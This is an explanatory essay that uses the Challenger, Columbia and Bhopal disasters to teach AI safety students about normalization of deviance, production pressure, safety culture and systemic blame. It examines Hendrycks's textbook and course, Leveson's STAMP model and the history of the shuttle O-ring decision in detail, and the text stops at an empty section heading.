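# Challenger, Columbia and Bhopal as teaching cases for AI safety students

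## Why AI safety courses teach old industrial disasters

Engineers and sociologists have studied the Challenger, Columbia and Bhopal accidents for decades. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with its whole crew. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over the surrounding city and killed thousands of people. None of these accidents involved AI, but they interest people who teach AI safety because each happened even though the organisation had written safety rules, trained staff and some warning.

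In his university textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that skill and good intentions are unlikely to protect AI developers from accidents, since they did not protect NASA or reactor engineers. NASA had the best scientists and engineers in the world, he writes, and strong reasons to get the Challenger launch right, because a schoolteacher was aboard and millions of schoolchildren were watching. Reactor engineers have had serious accidents even though they work from well-established physical theory and test their components to extremes. AI developers have no comparable theory of why their systems behave as they do, and their industry standards are looser.

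This seems to be a sound argument that a well-staffed AI company could have a disaster. It is less useful for estimating how likely one is, because it considers only organisations that failed.

### The disasters

Challenger broke apart about 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a sealed joint in one of the two booster rockets. NASA had chosen one of the crew, Christa McAuliffe, from more than 10,000 applicants to be the first teacher in space.

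Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, minutes before its planned landing, and its crew of seven died. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The hole it made let hot gas into the wing on re-entry.

On the night of 2 December 1984, a highly toxic chemical, methyl isocyanate, escaped from a plant in Bhopal owned by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide Corporation. Hendrycks puts the toll at thousands dead and up to half a million injured. Death counts vary widely, mostly because some include people who died of the effects years later.

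### Four lessons and their vocabulary

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase *normalization of deviance* in her study of the Challenger launch decision. It is the process by which people come to accept departures from a safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed them. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. If a part comes back from a successful flight with more damage than its specification allows, engineers have a precedent for accepting the same damage next time. Vaughan also described *structural secrecy*, in which the division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers even though no one is hiding it. Organisations with these problems often also have a *reversed burden of proof*, meaning that people who urge caution must prove the system is dangerous, when previously others had to prove it was safe.

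*Production pressure* is pressure from schedules, costs or rivals that makes safety work look like an obstacle. Any one of these can be enough, so a state agency with no competitors can still face production pressure from its launch schedule.

*Safety culture* is how seriously the people in an organisation take safety, and how that shows in what they do. *Systemic Factors*, a page of study questions on the textbook's website, has nearly the same definition. What people do matters most, since an organisation with many safety rules can still have a poor safety culture if staff no longer follow them or managers no longer ask about them.

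The remaining lesson is about blame, which tends to fall first on whoever touched the equipment last. That person works at what safety researchers call the *sharp end*, where operators act and accidents happen. The *blunt end* is the management, design, budget and regulation that shape operators' choices. When a worker at the sharp end opens the wrong valve, an executive at the blunt end may have cut the training budget two years earlier. The budget cut is an example of a *systemic cause*, a condition of the whole organisation or its surroundings that makes accidents more likely, rather than one broken part or one person's mistake. If the company fires the worker without restoring the training budget, the next worker will face the same systemic cause.

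A *near miss* is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Hendrycks describes a long dispute that depends partly on how near misses are interpreted. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in any system that combines complexity (so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee every failure) with tight coupling (trouble in one part spreads quickly to others). Other scholars answered him by pointing to *high reliability organisations*, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. Several of these organisations have had near misses. A follower of Perrow can say that luck prevented an accident, while an opponent can say that the safeguards worked as intended. Hendrycks thinks it is unclear which interpretation is correct. Engineers face the same ambiguity when they have to interpret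 a near miss in their own organisation.

Anyone who studies these cases also has to deal with *hindsight bias*, the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no human input between steps. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in older industries wrote safety cases long before AI companies did.

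### Challenger and Bhopal in the textbook

Hendrycks covers all four lessons, but only two of them come with a real disaster attached.

| Lesson | Where Hendrycks teaches it | Disasters he gives with it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Passages on drift in the safety-engineering chapter; a short story about an AI company | None |
| Production pressure | Section on the corporate AI race | Ford Pinto, Boeing's two crashes, Bhopal |
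| Safety culture | Section on organisational risks | Challenger, Chernobyl |
| Blame on operators | Table comparing old and new assumptions about accidents | None |

The section on organisational risks opens with Challenger. Hendrycks follows it with the explosion of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl in April 1986, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, and a leak of anthrax spores from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which caused at least 66 deaths. Earlier in the chapter, he blames competition for much of the danger from AI. He picks disasters with little or no rivalry behind them to show that ending the race would not end the danger. For example, he notes that the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely died down by the time of the Challenger disaster in January 1986.

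Hendrycks returns to Challenger a few pages later, this time as an example of poor safety culture, and writes that the effort to keep up the pace of launches overtook concern for safety. This is production pressure without a rival. The two passages are consistent as long as "competition" means a race against somebody else, but the distinction is easy to miss. For example, *Organizational Risks*, a study page on the book's website, has a model answer that blames organisational negligence and omits the launch schedule.

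In Hendrycks's account, people in an organisation with a good safety culture treat safety as one of their goals rather than a limit on their work. Leaders commit to it, everyone takes personal responsibility for it, and staff can raise problems without fear of punishment. Hendrycks also warns about alarm fatigue, in which people who hear warnings too often stop reacting to them. Alongside the accidents, he cites a disclosure by Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, that until 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros, which made the locks useless.

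The book's most direct treatment of normalization of deviance is a fictional story at the end of the same section. An AI company has hired a chief risk officer only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the company's last model was worryingly good at hacking and that the current safeguards will not hold for a much stronger one. The other executives are unconcerned, one of them because competitors do even less, and the officer reluctantly signs off. A few months after the new model's release, an inexperienced hacker uses it to get further into a large bank's network than any previous hacker, but he ultimately fails. The company blocks that kind of help but makes no fundamental changes. When the officer asks to delay the next model, the others reply that the hacker failed and that the company soon fixed the problem. The chief executive adds that things turned out fine last time.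 The officer resigns, bound by a non-disparagement agreement, and a more agreeable successor approves the plan. A month after the next model's release, terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

In the story, the executives take a near miss as proof of safety, require proof of danger rather than proof of safety, and use a rival's low standards as an excuse. The story is weaker as a teaching case because Hendrycks invented it. The executives are so plainly wrong that students can finish the page sure that they would have sided with the risk officer, but the right decision was not that obvious to the people who launched Challenger.

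Bhopal appears elsewhere in the chapter, as the last of three industrial examples in the part on the corporate AI race. Ford, under pressure from foreign carmakers, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, hurrying to match its rival Airbus, introduced new flight-control software without enough testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. At Bhopal, investigators found that safety standards had fallen well before the leak, as the company cut maintenance and training while profits shrank. Hendrycks gives Bhopal one paragraph and writes that people often consider the disaster a consequence of competitive pressures. The hedge is reasonable, because cutting costs at a struggling plant is different from racing a rival to market. The paragraph omits Union Carbide's later claim that a worker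 had sabotaged the plant, which bears more directly on blame than anything else in the Bhopal story.

### Blame and drift in the safety-engineering chapter

Hendrycks explains the theory behind the lessons on blame and drift three chapters later, starting with older accident models. In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A bow tie diagram has the accident in the middle, with measures that prevent it on the left and measures that limit the damage on the right. In a fault tree, an analyst works back from the bad outcome to everything that could have caused it. In all of these models, an accident is the end of a line of causes, and an analyst who follows the line backwards usually stops at a broken component or a human error.

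Hendrycks objects to this for three reasons. First, accidents can happen when nothing has broken. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because the jolt of its legs unfolding triggered the touchdown sensors, and the software then shut off the engines. Every part worked as designed. Second, causes can form loops, so there is no first cause to find. Third, the conditions around an event sometimes matter more than the event itself, just as a poor diet makes illness more likely although no single meal causes it.

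He then introduces the sharp and blunt ends with the example of a crowded party where guests keep spilling their drinks. The organiser could call the people who spilled drinks last time and ask them to be more careful, but this sharp-end remedy would probably fail. Blunt-end remedies, such as a bigger room or a shorter guest list, would work better because the crowding makes people bump into each other. Students can easily agree with this example, but it is harder for them to resist blaming someone when thousands of people are dead and a named worker was on shift.

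The systemic factors he lists next are regulation, social pressure, competitive pressure, the cost of safety measures, safety culture, and what he calls technosolutionism, trying to fix every problem by adding technology. Technosolutionism is a common temptation in AI, where a company can respond to a model's failure by having another model monitor it.

He then covers *STAMP* (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STAMP treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints across a whole system of people and machines. A safety constraint rules out some dangerous state, and each level of an organisation is responsible for enforcing these constraints on the level below. Regulators do this for the company, managers for the staff, and staff for the equipment. The Mars Polar Lander shows how STAMP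 differs from older models. A search for a broken part finds nothing, but under STAMP the failure was that nothing in the design or testing enforced the constraint that the engines must not shut off above the ground.

An analyst who applies STAMP describes four things:

- the safety structure, meaning the unsafe conditions to avoid and the people or components that prevent each one
- the ways in which that structure can decay, through worn equipment or through pressure to skip checks
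- what each operator, human or automated, must know about how the process works in order to act safely, including the conditions its designers assumed
- the cultural and political setting, such as a government that wants results quickly

The item on decay is very close to Vaughan's idea. Hendrycks writes that if being less careful does not soon lead to an accident, developers may start to think that care is unnecessary. He finds the same pattern in the *drift into failure* model of Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, which describes how a series of small changes, each harmless by itself, can leave a system far more dangerous than anyone chose to make it. Hendrycks does not mention Challenger, the case in which Vaughan worked out the idea in detail, in either passage. He names none of the three disasters in the pages on systemic factors and accident models.

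Hendrycks contrasts STAMP with older thinking in a table of old and new assumptions. One row replaces the assumption that operator error causes most accidents with the view that operator error is itself a product of various factors in the operator's environment. Another replaces the assumption that people must assign blame to learn from accidents and prevent more with an effort to understand how the behaviour of the whole system contributed.

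He does not always meet this demanding standard himself. In the opening chapter, he first attributes the Chernobyl explosion to an inadequately prepared night crew who mishandled a test, and mentions flaws in the reactor's design and operating procedures a few pages later. The study page on the website keeps the crew and "poor safety protocols" but omits the design. If he can write the table and still slip into sharp-end explanation when he has one sentence for a disaster, his students will too.

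### The earlier course, and the missing Columbia

Before the textbook, Hendrycks made an online course, Introduction to ML Safety, for people who already knew machine learning (ML). *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the post that launched it, gives a somewhat different reason for teaching safety engineering. The course makers thought it unclear how closely AI safety resembles any particular older problem, such as making cars or planes safer. They wanted to teach the "systems view", meaning abstract lessons that had proved useful across many industries, including some, like information security, where an intelligent adversary tries to make things go wrong.

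This is a sensible way to avoid a bad analogy, and Hendrycks later warned in the textbook against copying safety methods directly from rockets or power plants. But it gives a teacher little reason to spend an hour on one industry's accident. *Schedule*, the course's list of lectures for its early 2023 intake, includes a lecture on accident models. The topics are failure modes and effects analysis (a method for ranking the ways a component can fail), the bow tie and Swiss cheese models, layered defences, nonlinear causality, emergence and STAMP. No disaster is listed. The plan doesn't require the lecturer to discuss Challenger, though it may well come up, since a topic list is weak evidence of what a lecturer says.

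The readings for a guided eight-week version of the course show the same pattern. In the week on safety engineering, the optional readings were an MIT tutorial on STAMP and papers by Leveson and her colleagues. The compulsory reading was about either AI takeover or inputs that researchers construct to fool language models. Challenger did not appear in the readings until week seven, five weeks after the accident theory. That week's assigned reading was *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper by Hendrycks and two colleagues. One part of it, *Organizational Risks* (2023), opens with a passage on Challenger and Chernobyl that Hendrycks later reused almost word for word in the textbook.

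Columbia is harder to find than Challenger or Bhopal. The textbook's index lists Challenger but not Columbia. That alone is weak evidence, since the index also omits Bhopal, which is in the book. But Columbia is also absent from the sections on organisational risks, systemic factors and accident models, where a reader would look for it. This seems a real loss, because NASA investigated the Challenger accident publicly and made reforms, yet lost Columbia and its crew seventeen years after Challenger. Few cases better show whether an organisation keeps what it has learned, a question AI companies will face after their own incidents.

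### Leveson's casebook

Leveson still uses accidents in her own teaching. Her safety engineering textbook has chapters on why accidents occur, the role of humans in safety, accident models and learning from events, followed by about 185 pages of appendices on real accidents, more than a quarter of the book. One appendix covers Challenger and Columbia together. The petrochemicals appendix covers Bhopal, Seveso, Flixborough, Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, and the nuclear power appendix covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Another appendix covers what may be the closest case to AI, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses.

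Her work reaches the AI courses mostly through her theory. Hendrycks, in *Safety Engineering*, the web page for the textbook's fourth chapter, recommends her earlier book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) alongside Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. Other writers have applied system safety to AI independently of Hendrycks. Dobbe, in a chapter held by Delft University of Technology, draws seven lessons for AI from the field. He starts from its core assumption that design choices about the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe. The analysis has to cover the system from end to end, including where people use it and whom it affects, which corresponds to the blunt end.

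An AI student can therefore learn STAMP in some detail without working through any of the accidents in Leveson's appendices. That may be enough for some purposes, since one can analyse a new system with STAMP without knowing much about shuttles. It is less adequate for judging the claims about blame. "Operator error is a product of various environmental factors" is a strong statement, and a sceptical student could reasonably ask whether some operators are simply careless. The student can't answer that from the table. They would need to know what the operators at a particular plant had in front of them on the night of the accident, what their managers had switched off, and who had decided that the plant could run that way.

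## How O-ring damage became acceptable before Challenger

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. By the time one of these joints leaked and destroyed Challenger, engineers had known for more than eight years that the joints did not behave as designed. They had measured the damage, argued about it in memos and briefed NASA headquarters on it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) quotes so many of those memos and briefings that readers can see how each decision looked to the people who made it.

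### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol's proposal last of four on design, but it was the cheapest, and the selection officials thought its technical problems were easy to correct.

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Where two cases met, the rim of the upper one fit into a U-shaped groove on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. Workers packed putty in front of the rings to keep hot gas off the rubber. The designers expected gas pressure at ignition to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the primary O-ring into the gap. If that ring failed to seal, the secondary O-ring was supposed to stop the leak. Workers assembled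 these "field joints" at the launch site. A separate joint with its own pair of O-rings attached the nozzle.

In 1977, Thiokol filled a test case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint more tightly. Instead, the metal surfaces bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, an effect engineers called joint rotation. Thiokol did not think it would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed and wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A 1979 memo he drafted for his branch chief to sign warned that the secondary O-ring could lose contact with the metal completely. The commission found no reply, and the design stayed as it was.

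The second ring was meant to seal the joint if the first failed, but joint rotation loosened both. If each ring failed once in a hundred firings, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together only once in ten thousand. That calculation was wrong for these rings because the same movement of the metal could make both fail. This is a simple case of an error that *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes, in which organisations multiply low failure probabilities for separate components and then ignore the tiny result.

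Marshall's managers acknowledged the problem on paper in December 1982, when they reclassified the joint from "1R" to "1". The R stood for redundancy, so the new label meant that the failure of one O-ring could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for a part like this, so an official at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. But managers at NASA and Thiokol kept relying on the second ring. Several told the commission they had thought the second ring would fail only if the dimensions of the parts combined badly, a qualification that did not appear in the official document.

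### Damage, explanation, acceptance

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, so the original standard was no damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes how the people responsible for the boosters repeatedly found unexpected damage after a flight, acknowledged that the risk had gone up, studied the evidence, formally accepted the risk and flew again.

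On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, a primary O-ring in a field joint eroded by 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty, which let a jet of hot gas hit one spot on the ring. Nobody entered the damage in Marshall's problem-tracking system, and it did not come up at the top-level review before the next flight.

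The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with O-ring erosion in both a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol had already calculated that the worst possible jet of hot gas would remove 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Marshall's problem report concluded that the damage was no reason to delay future launches, and the top-level review before the next flight accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The standard had changed from allowing no damage to allowing any damage below 0.090 inches, a limit about 5% below what the ring had survived in the test.

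The same month, Ray's branch chief warned in writing that if the putty failed, gas could burn both rings and cause a catastrophe. In April, NASA's deputy administrator asked for a formal review of how workers sealed the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 and its final answer in August 1985. The shuttle flew eight times in between.

Meanwhile, a safety check was making the damage more common. Before each launch, technicians blew air between the two O-rings to test for leaks, and the air punched holes in the putty. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch (psi), the share of flights with nozzle O-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, told the commission that he knew about the effect and that it concerned him. But he had a reason to keep the pressure high, because at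 lower pressures the putty could hold the air in by itself and hide a ring that was not sealing.

### The cold launch and the waived constraint

The launch of 24 January 1985 followed an extreme drop in temperature in Florida. The O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch until then. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time a secondary ring showed signs of heat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, inspected the boosters and found the grease between the rings "blackened just like coal". He considered this more serious than earlier damage. In earlier launches, a jet of hot gas had usually hit a ring that had already sealed. This time the gas eroded the ring and flowed around it before it had sealed.

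Two weeks later, Thiokol produced its most detailed analysis so far. It concluded that cold had made the leak more likely, that the next flight could have the same problem, and that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy, who had asked for the analysis, took it to the next level of review as an 18-page briefing that mentioned temperature. By the top-level review, the briefing had been cut to a single page that left temperature out. On that page, "redundancy" was one reason given for accepting the risk, although Marshall had formally stopped classifying the joint as redundant more than two years earlier.

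Thiokol also tested how well the O-ring rubber sprang back after being squeezed. In a real booster, the ring had well under a second to seal. In the test at 100°F, it stayed in contact with a metal surface that moved away from it. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the 0.090 inches that engineers had calculated as the maximum. The secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inches but held. Mulloy responded with a *launch constraint*, which Marshall defined as blocking flights until someone had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's last.

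Mulloy explained that a constraint required him to discuss the problem before each flight and check that the damage was still within past experience. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if damage to the nozzle joint had far exceeded the model's prediction, the same kind of model for the field joints was suspect too. He answered that the leak test on that nozzle had used only 100 psi, so the putty had probably hidden a bad O-ring, while the field joints were already tested at 200 psi. That was a reasonable explanation for one joint on one flight, but NASA had a similar explanation each time. In October 1985, hot gas again got past primary O-rings in two field joints, this time at 75°F.

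By then, some Thiokol engineers were alarmed. Boisjoly wrote to his vice president in July that a repeat of the nozzle failure in a field joint could kill the crew. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling wrote a report on the team trying to fix the seals. It began with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. Marshall's engineering director had wanted long-open items off the list, and in December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although the work was unfinished. When asked why, Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said, "Because I was asked to do it." Someone marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called this a clerical error, but it kept the constraint from coming up as an open item in the review.

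### What headquarters did not hear

NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol certified their own parts at Level IV. Marshall's project managers reviewed them at Level III, the shuttle programme office in Houston at Level II, and headquarters at Level I. The Rogers Commission reports in its chapter on the launch decision that Jesse Moore, who ran Level I, and Arnold Aldrich, who ran Level II, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

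Aldrich listed the ways he might have learned about the O-ring erosion. Marshall did not class the erosion as an anomaly, so it sent his office no anomaly reports about it. Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on the erosion in August 1985, but they bypassed him. When Marshall ordered new steel cases to test a better joint, the money came directly from headquarters, so he did not see the purchase either. Each of these arrangements had an ordinary administrative purpose, and together they are a good example of structural secrecy.

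The commission was troubled by what it saw as a tendency at Marshall to keep serious problems internal instead of reporting them to higher management. It also found that Marshall had broken NASA's rules by not reporting launch constraints to Level II. Headquarters was partly to blame too, because officials there heard about every earlier case of erosion at the August briefing. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to justify fixing the joint before the next flight, but the officials accepted the briefing's recommendation to keep flying the shuttle.

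### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Ebeling learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall to around 20°F overnight and called Thiokol's engineers together. A first call with Marshall followed, and a longer one at 8:45 p.m. connected Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the recommendation that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

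The engineers' case depended on how quickly the O-rings sealed. For the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, the secondary ring could probably seal the joint if the primary leaked. After that, joint rotation made this steadily less likely. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be slower to seal, and compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring took too long, the secondary might no longer be able to seal the joint. The engineers presented the history of erosion, the spring-back tests and the soot from the January 1985 flight, but when Boisjoly was asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't.

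Marshall's managers had real objections to Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Gas had also got past the seals in October at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. An O-ring had sealed at 30°F in two laboratory tests, although not in an actual joint. NASA officials later said they had resisted the recommendation because the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it NASA might not be able to fly until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

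Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, used sketches and photographs to argue against launching, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said that they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that if it failed to seal, the secondary ring would seal instead.

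When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Thiokol recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Kennedy, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative there, kept objecting. He told Mulloy that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's tested range. About half an hour later, Mulloy phoned Aldrich to warn him that NASA would probably lose the boosters' main parachutes because rough seas had driven off the recovery ships, but he did not mention the O-rings.

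Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe to launch, which he said was the opposite of a normal review. Lund agreed, and said he realised only days later that his team had spent the evening trying to prove that the motor would fail. He said they "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

Nobody could have proved that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof would have been wrong, because five of the six field joints held the next day. Nobody could have proved that the launch was safe either, since no shuttle had flown below 53°F and no full-size motor had been fired below 40°F. Because neither side could prove its case, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose, so reversing that burden was enough to reverse the decision.

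### What the temperature record contained

The managers on the call looked at the flights with damaged O-rings, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no obvious pattern between temperature and damage. The managers did not look at the undamaged flights, nearly all of which had been warm. The Rogers Commission included those flights. Its flight table also gives the leak-test pressures, so a reader can check whether the higher pressure, rather than the cold, explains the damage.

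| Flights with recovered boosters | Field-joint damage at 63°F or below | Field-joint damage at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| All flights before Challenger's last | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| Only flights with the 200 psi leak test | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. Counting only the flights with the high-pressure test, it would be about 1 in 90. These odds make the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the data. But anyone on the call could have counted the flights that evening, regardless of how well the engineers drew their charts.

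Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, did a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They fitted a logistic regression, a curve that relates the probability of damage to temperature, to data from the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters. At the launch temperature of 31°F, the curve gives each of the six primary field-joint O-rings a just over 80% chance of damage, so about five would be expected to be damaged. Most damaged rings still sealed, so they also estimated how often erosion would lead to the failure of both rings in a joint. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

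The 13% is a rough estimate because the curve is extrapolated to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Still, it suggests that even a perfect analysis that night would have found that Challenger was more likely than not to survive. The analysis would also have shown that the risk would be several times lower on a warmer day. That should have been enough to delay the launch, but it would not have met the standard of proof that Lund thought he had to meet.

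### What 24 safe flights could show

Before the accident, all 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. If the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight is *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24, which is 5% when *p* is about 11.7%. By the usual 95% standard, 24 safe flights were too few to rule out a loss rate of one flight in nine.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman noted that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, he wrote, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 safe flights before Challenger did little to show which figure was right. That record had a 78.6% chance if the engineers were right and a 99.98% chance if management was right, so it was only about 1.27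 times as likely under management's figure. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should have ended up 56% confident in management's. It would have taken about 300 flights without a loss to favour management's figure by 20 to 1.

These sums also assume that every flight carried the same risk, but a launch at 31°F was not like the ones before it. And they make the flights look safer than they were, because they count a safe return as a plain success even if an O-ring had eroded. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, quotes at length Feynman's argument that erosion was a warning, since the design did not allow for any. He wrote that the lack of a catastrophe so far was "no guarantee that it will not the next time". NASA had said that a ring eroded a third of the way to failure had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a bridge designed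 to carry a load without cracking has no safety factor if that load cracks a beam a third of the way through.

The shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. The chance of two or more losses was about 39% if the engineers' estimate was right, and less than one in a million if management's was. The losses had different causes, and NASA redesigned the booster joint after the first, so 1 in 67.5 doesn't measure any single risk. Even so, the record is easily consistent with the engineers' estimate but not with management's.

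If Challenger had returned safely, the flight would probably have counted as the shuttle programme's 25th success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat near misses as successes. Their participants, who included NASA staff, read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions under time pressure. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants were more willing to drive a Mars rover through bad weather if they knew that earlier rovers had narrowly escaped damage. These results show that people can read a full description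 of a near miss and still treat it as a success, but not how strong the effect is in a real review, because participants had nothing at stake when they judged a fictional manager.

### Rule-followers or culpable managers

Vaughan concluded that the people who approved the launch were competent, followed their organisation's procedures and sincerely believed that the launch was safe, because years of procedure had taught them to. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts her account with the "amoral calculator" view, in which managers weigh what they would gain by breaking a safety rule and decide to break it.

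McDonald and Boisjoly held the managers responsible, McDonald in a memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), and Boisjoly in years of lectures on the launch decision as a failure of ethics. The official verdict was closer to their view. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarises it as finding that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous.

Vaughan's account fits the years before 1986 well. The engineers had accepted the damage too, in writing and with calculations. The night before the launch, Boisjoly described the secondary ring's performance in the first 0.17 seconds as his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. The letter asking Marshall to close the O-ring problem in December 1985 went out under McDonald's name. These two fought hardest against the launch but had gone along with accepting the damage until then, so bad character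 is a poor explanation for why it became acceptable.

The description "rule-following" is harder to defend. The rules required Marshall to report the launch constraint to Level II, but it did not, and the 1983 waiver bypassed the formal board that should have considered it. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that everyone knew about the O-rings and that the review record would show it, but the commission found that the record for Challenger's last flight did not mention them.

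There is no good evidence that anyone approved the launch expecting it to fail, which counts heavily against the amoral calculator account. But a manager can still be to blame for a sincere belief if he had a duty to check it. Feynman left open whether NASA's leaders had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect their funding or had "sincerely believed it to be true", but he thought even sincere belief showed an almost incredible failure to talk to their own engineers.

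The main disagreement is about whether Marshall's managers changed their standard on the evening of 27 January. If they questioned Thiokol as they always had, the launch was another instance of Vaughan's cycle. If they changed the standard because they disliked Thiokol's answer, the years of gradual drift do not excuse them. Hardy testified that the discussion was much like those before many earlier flights, while Lund and Boisjoly testified that it was the reverse of a normal review. Each had reasons to remember it that way. Mulloy's own defence probably supports Lund's account, though. He argued that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joint and that 24 shuttles had flown successfully without one. By that reasoning, managers could launch because no rule forbade it, and anyone who objected had to prove that a new rule was needed.

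## Schedule pressure and a weak safety organisation before Columbia

When Mulloy objected that Thiokol's advice might ground the shuttle until April, NASA was already far behind its own plans. An early plan was for the shuttle to fly once a week. In 1985, the target was 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA flew nine that year, its most until then, and ran short of spare parts and training time. The Rogers Commission found that relying on the shuttle as the country's main launcher had put NASA under "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

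After Challenger, President Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites. Production pressure returned in another form, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces largely to one date, 19 February 2004. This shows how production pressure can work without anyone ordering a shortcut. Managers commit to a date, and small delays use up the spare time before it. After that, a problem threatens the date if it could hold up a launch, but not if it counts as maintenance.

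### Less money and fewer people

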